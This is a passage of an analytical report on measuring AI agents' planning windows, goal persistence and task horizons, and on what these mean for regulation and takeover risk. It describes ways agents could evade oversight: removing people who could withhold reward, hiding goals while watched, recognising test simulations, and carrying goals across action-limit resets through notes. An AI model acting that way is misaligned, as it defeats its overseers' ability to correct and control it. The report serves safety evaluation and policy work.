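Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the horizon curve can't show that agents recover better once they have settled into a task, even if the risk appears to fall. The curve compares different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard ones can make the risk appear to fall when it is constant within every task.

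For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. It completes about 25% of the ten-hour tasks and 12.5% of the twenty-hour ones (calculated for this report). Three-quarters of the runs therefore fail in the first ten hours, but only half of the remaining runs appear to fail in the next ten. This is because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind, not because the agent improves.

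Zhao shows that running each task more than once can help. If the risk is constant within a task, completing a ten-hour task twice in a row is as likely as completing a twenty-hour task once (12.5% in the example). If the risk falls as a task goes on, the single long run is more likely to succeed, because its later hours are safer than starting again. If the risk rises, the two short runs are more likely to succeed.

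This test gave no clear sign of a falling risk for any model in METR's data. Comparisons between separate batches of runs pointed to a rising risk for all five of the strongest models in the original data, and for three of the five models in the newer data that allowed such a comparison. But when Zhao used every pair of runs and kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, the results didn't point to a rising risk for any of the ten strongest models. The test also assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that long tasks are like extended versions of short ones. A rising risk could mean that errors accumulate, or only that long tasks are harder for an AI than their human times suggest. AI assistants did much of the mathematical and coding work, which Zhao, the sole author, checked, so an independent replication would be valuable.

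*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that when models such as GPT-5.5 answer without writing out any reasoning, they have a horizon of about three minutes, and that horizons measured this way have doubled roughly once a year since 2019. On METR's tasks, where agents can write, use tools and read the results, recent horizons have doubled about every four months. At these rates, the horizon without written reasoning would grow fourfold in two years, while the horizon on METR's tasks would grow 64-fold.

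The comparison suggests that much of the recent growth depends on working through a task in steps, but it doesn't show that recovery from errors is responsible. A model can use written reasoning to look further ahead as well as to correct itself, and the two sets of tasks are different. METR also observes that agents are faster than people partly because they often write code correctly in one attempt, where people work by trial and error. On those tasks the agents are making fewer errors rather than recovering from them.

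The best reading is that agents now fail less often per unit of work, but nobody has separated the reasons. Little evidence supports forecasts that treat a longer task horizon as longer foresight, or those that attribute the longer horizon entirely to recovery from errors.

### Two criteria for regulators

Some regulatory proposals depend on which horizon matters. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) singles out "long-term planning agents", which plan over a long time horizon far more effectively than people do. If people might one day withhold such an agent's reward, it has a strong reason to remove them from the loop when it gets the chance. The paper proposes to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and to control the resources needed to build them. It also proposes mandatory reporting, according to a library abstract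 of the paper.

Whether this rule covers a system with a short planning window and a lasting goal depends on how inspectors measure its horizon. If they count the steps it simulates, the system could plan six weeks at a time and pass. If they assess whether it prefers plans that it expects to serve a distant goal, the rule covers it, because a terminal value gives it that preference. This broader reading fits the reason for the proposal better. An agent wants to stop people from withholding its reward because it cares about future reward, however many steps it simulates.

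The broader reading is harder to enforce, though, because inspectors would have to find out what the system's plans are for. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) reports that the only specific test Cohen and colleagues suggest for dangerous capability is the amount of computing used in training. That test could cover a short-window system by accident if its model was large enough. It could also miss a system built from a smaller model, a set of notes, and software that keeps prompting the model toward the same goal.

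Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take without human involvement. Developers can exclude actions that are obviously dangerous on their own, but nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimized actions is safe. Developers would therefore submit a list of permitted actions, the maximum number the agent may take in a row, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. An agent that hadn't finished by the limit could consult a person and continue under careful supervision. The limit could count only actions that affect the outside world, not internal reasoning.

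This rule doesn't depend on how far ahead an agent plans, so it covers the short-window system. It also becomes more important as agents get better at recovery, because less reliable agents mostly fail before anyone needs to stop them. An agent with a 1% chance of fatal error per step would reach a limit of 500 steps in fewer than 1% of runs, compared with about 61% for an agent with a 0.1% chance (calculated for this report).

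A limit on the length of action sequences is weak because the count can restart while the goal continues. With a limit of 500 actions, a supervisor would review a 50,000-action project 100 times, while the agent's notes carried its goal from one block to the next. As with goal drift, a supervisor who judged only the latest block could miss the problem. The limit would also restrict an agent that only runs thousands of routine database queries.

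Groups of agents are another difficulty. Osogami suggests counting the combined actions of agents that work together, but has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to work separately, so a limit on each agent would not have covered most of what the group did.

The reasoning from short sequences to long ones also has a gap. Osogami would allow sequences of length T after enough evidence that sequences of length T − 1 carry very low risk. One extra action is unlikely to make much difference, but extending the limit from 100 actions to 1,000 would take 900 rounds of evidence, so regulators would face pressure to take larger steps. An agent that behaves well until it has enough access would also appear low-risk at every length shorter than the one at which it misbehaves. Osogami notes that agents might behave harmlessly until a set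 date.

### Three invented systems

The measures can rank the same systems in different orders. Consider three invented ones.

The forecaster simulates ten years of world shipping every morning to set that day's freight prices. Its only goal is a high accuracy score that evening, after which the software erases everything. The founder plans one week at a time, but its goal is for one company to dominate its industry in ten years. Its notes preserve the goal through restarts, and it repairs 90% of its errors. The contractor completes month-long engineering projects on its own. At the end of each month, a person inspects the work, deletes the notes and gives it a new goal.

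| Measure | Forecaster | Founder | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning window | Ten years | One week | One week |
| Goal reach | This evening | Ten years | End of the month |
| Goal persistence | One day | Years | One month |
| Task horizon | One hour | One month | One month |
| Long-term planning agent, by steps simulated | Yes | No | No |
| Long-term planning agent, by what its plans serve | No | Yes | No |
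| Stopped by a limit of 500 actions | No | Yes | Yes |

An assessor who compared planning windows would worry most about the forecaster, while one who compared task horizons would worry equally about the founder and the contractor. If a takeover would take more than a month, only the founder meets Carlsmith's time condition. The founder's notes would keep it working toward the same goal while it gathered money and influence.

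The founder may still be unlikely to attempt a takeover, because it might have strong inhibitions against harming people or readily accept correction. But it is the one whose goal could give it a reason to try, so an assessor with limited time should start with it.

The contractor resembles an example Carlsmith uses to show that people can get long-range results from short-range systems. Someone who can't think of a legal and ethical way to make a billion dollars by the end of next year repeatedly asks an AI for the next step. The AI's only goal is the reward for its latest suggestion. If the person can recognize good suggestions, the AI does best by offering them, and only the person pursues the long-term goal. A person who judges poorly will probably get plans that look good but don't work, which is bad for that person but isn't an attempt at takeover.

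This reassurance depends on the monthly reset being real. If a person reads only the contractor's own summary and approves whatever it proposes next, the contractor is still choosing the goal. Deleting notes also doesn't remove a disposition that training put into the model, which could favor the same outcome every month. The software limits the contractor's persistence to one month, but an evaluator would still have to check the model for such a disposition.

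A small change in the software could make the forecaster dangerous. Suppose someone asks it each morning which prices would give the firm the most power in ten years, and lets it act on the answer. Its long planning window would then serve a distant and persistent goal. Carlsmith shares the worry that people could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. An assessment of a model alone is therefore incomplete, and needs repeating when someone puts the model into a new loop.

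### Why the planning window still matters

An agent can recover only from errors that can be undone. Suppose one in five errors in the earlier calculation can't be. Even if the agent repairs all the others perfectly, it faces a 0.2% chance of a fatal error at each step, and half of all runs end within about 346 steps (calculated for this report). To last longer, the agent has to avoid the irreversible errors, by looking far enough ahead or by following a good rule.

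A takeover would probably include steps that can't be retried, and it would have opponents. Short planning windows tend to fail under these conditions. An agent might gather money or computing power by trial and error for months, but if it acts openly against people and fails, they may shut it down before it can learn from the attempt. A short planning window is therefore more reassuring about the last stage of a takeover than about the preparations.

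Hiding a goal during testing may also need foresight, because the system has to give up something now for an advantage after testing ends. A system that looks only one conversation ahead won't work this out for itself. It could still hide its goal if training had given it a general rule, such as always appearing cooperative when watched, or if its terminal value favored being trusted.

A long planning window can also help supervisors, who may find a dangerous step in the system's written plans years before it happens. Barak and Edelman argue that more foresight soon stops helping, which suggests that very long windows add little, but the difference between one day and one year could be large.

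An assessment of takeover risk should include the planning window, mainly because it helps predict how a system would handle steps it can take only once. The window is a poor test of whether the system has any reason to take those steps.

### What an evaluator could test

Recovery is the easiest to test directly. Zhao recommends running the same task many times at each of several lengths and inserting errors on purpose. An evaluator could stop a task after one, two, four and eight hours, and in some runs replace a correct file with a wrong one at a known point. The share of inserted errors that the agent repairs would measure recovery separately from how often it makes its own errors. If newer models repaired a larger share but made errors as often as before, recovery would explain their longer horizons.

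The evaluator could estimate the planning window by placing traps at different distances. An agent that avoids a dead end five steps away but walks into one ten steps away probably looks between five and ten steps ahead. The traps need to be unfamiliar, because an agent that has learned a rule about them can avoid them without looking ahead.

Measuring goal reach requires making an agent choose between its present task and a future benefit. In a closed simulation, the agent could give up part of its current score for a benefit that arrives an hour, a month or five years after its task ends. Its instructions would not mention the benefit. If the agent makes this trade regardless of the delay, its goals extend past the task. If it never does, its goals may end with the task, or the benefit offered may have been irrelevant to them. The test therefore has to use several kinds of benefit, including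 money, computing power and protection from changes to the agent's goal.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes early plans for "propensity evaluations", which would assess whether AI systems may take catastrophic actions in practice, rather than whether they can.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that any test of this kind would reveal dangerous tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research center where Cohen was a fellow, explains that it is hard to find out whether a system would escape human control without giving it a chance to do so. A capable system may also recognize a simulation and behave well in it.

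Even without deception, rare misbehavior takes many tests to rule out. To be 95% confident that a system misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 opportunities, an evaluator needs about 3,000 trials with no misbehavior (calculated for this report). The evaluator would learn more from a single clear case of an agent interfering with attempts to correct it than from hundreds of clean runs.

Goal persistence is partly an exception, because part of it is implemented in ordinary software that people can read. An inspector can find out who writes the goal, where the system stores it, whether the agent can edit that file, and what happens to the agent's notes when someone cancels the project. The inspector can then cancel a project and see whether anything restarts it. None of these checks depends on the model answering questions honestly, and an inspector could have used them to tell the founder from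 the contractor on the first day.
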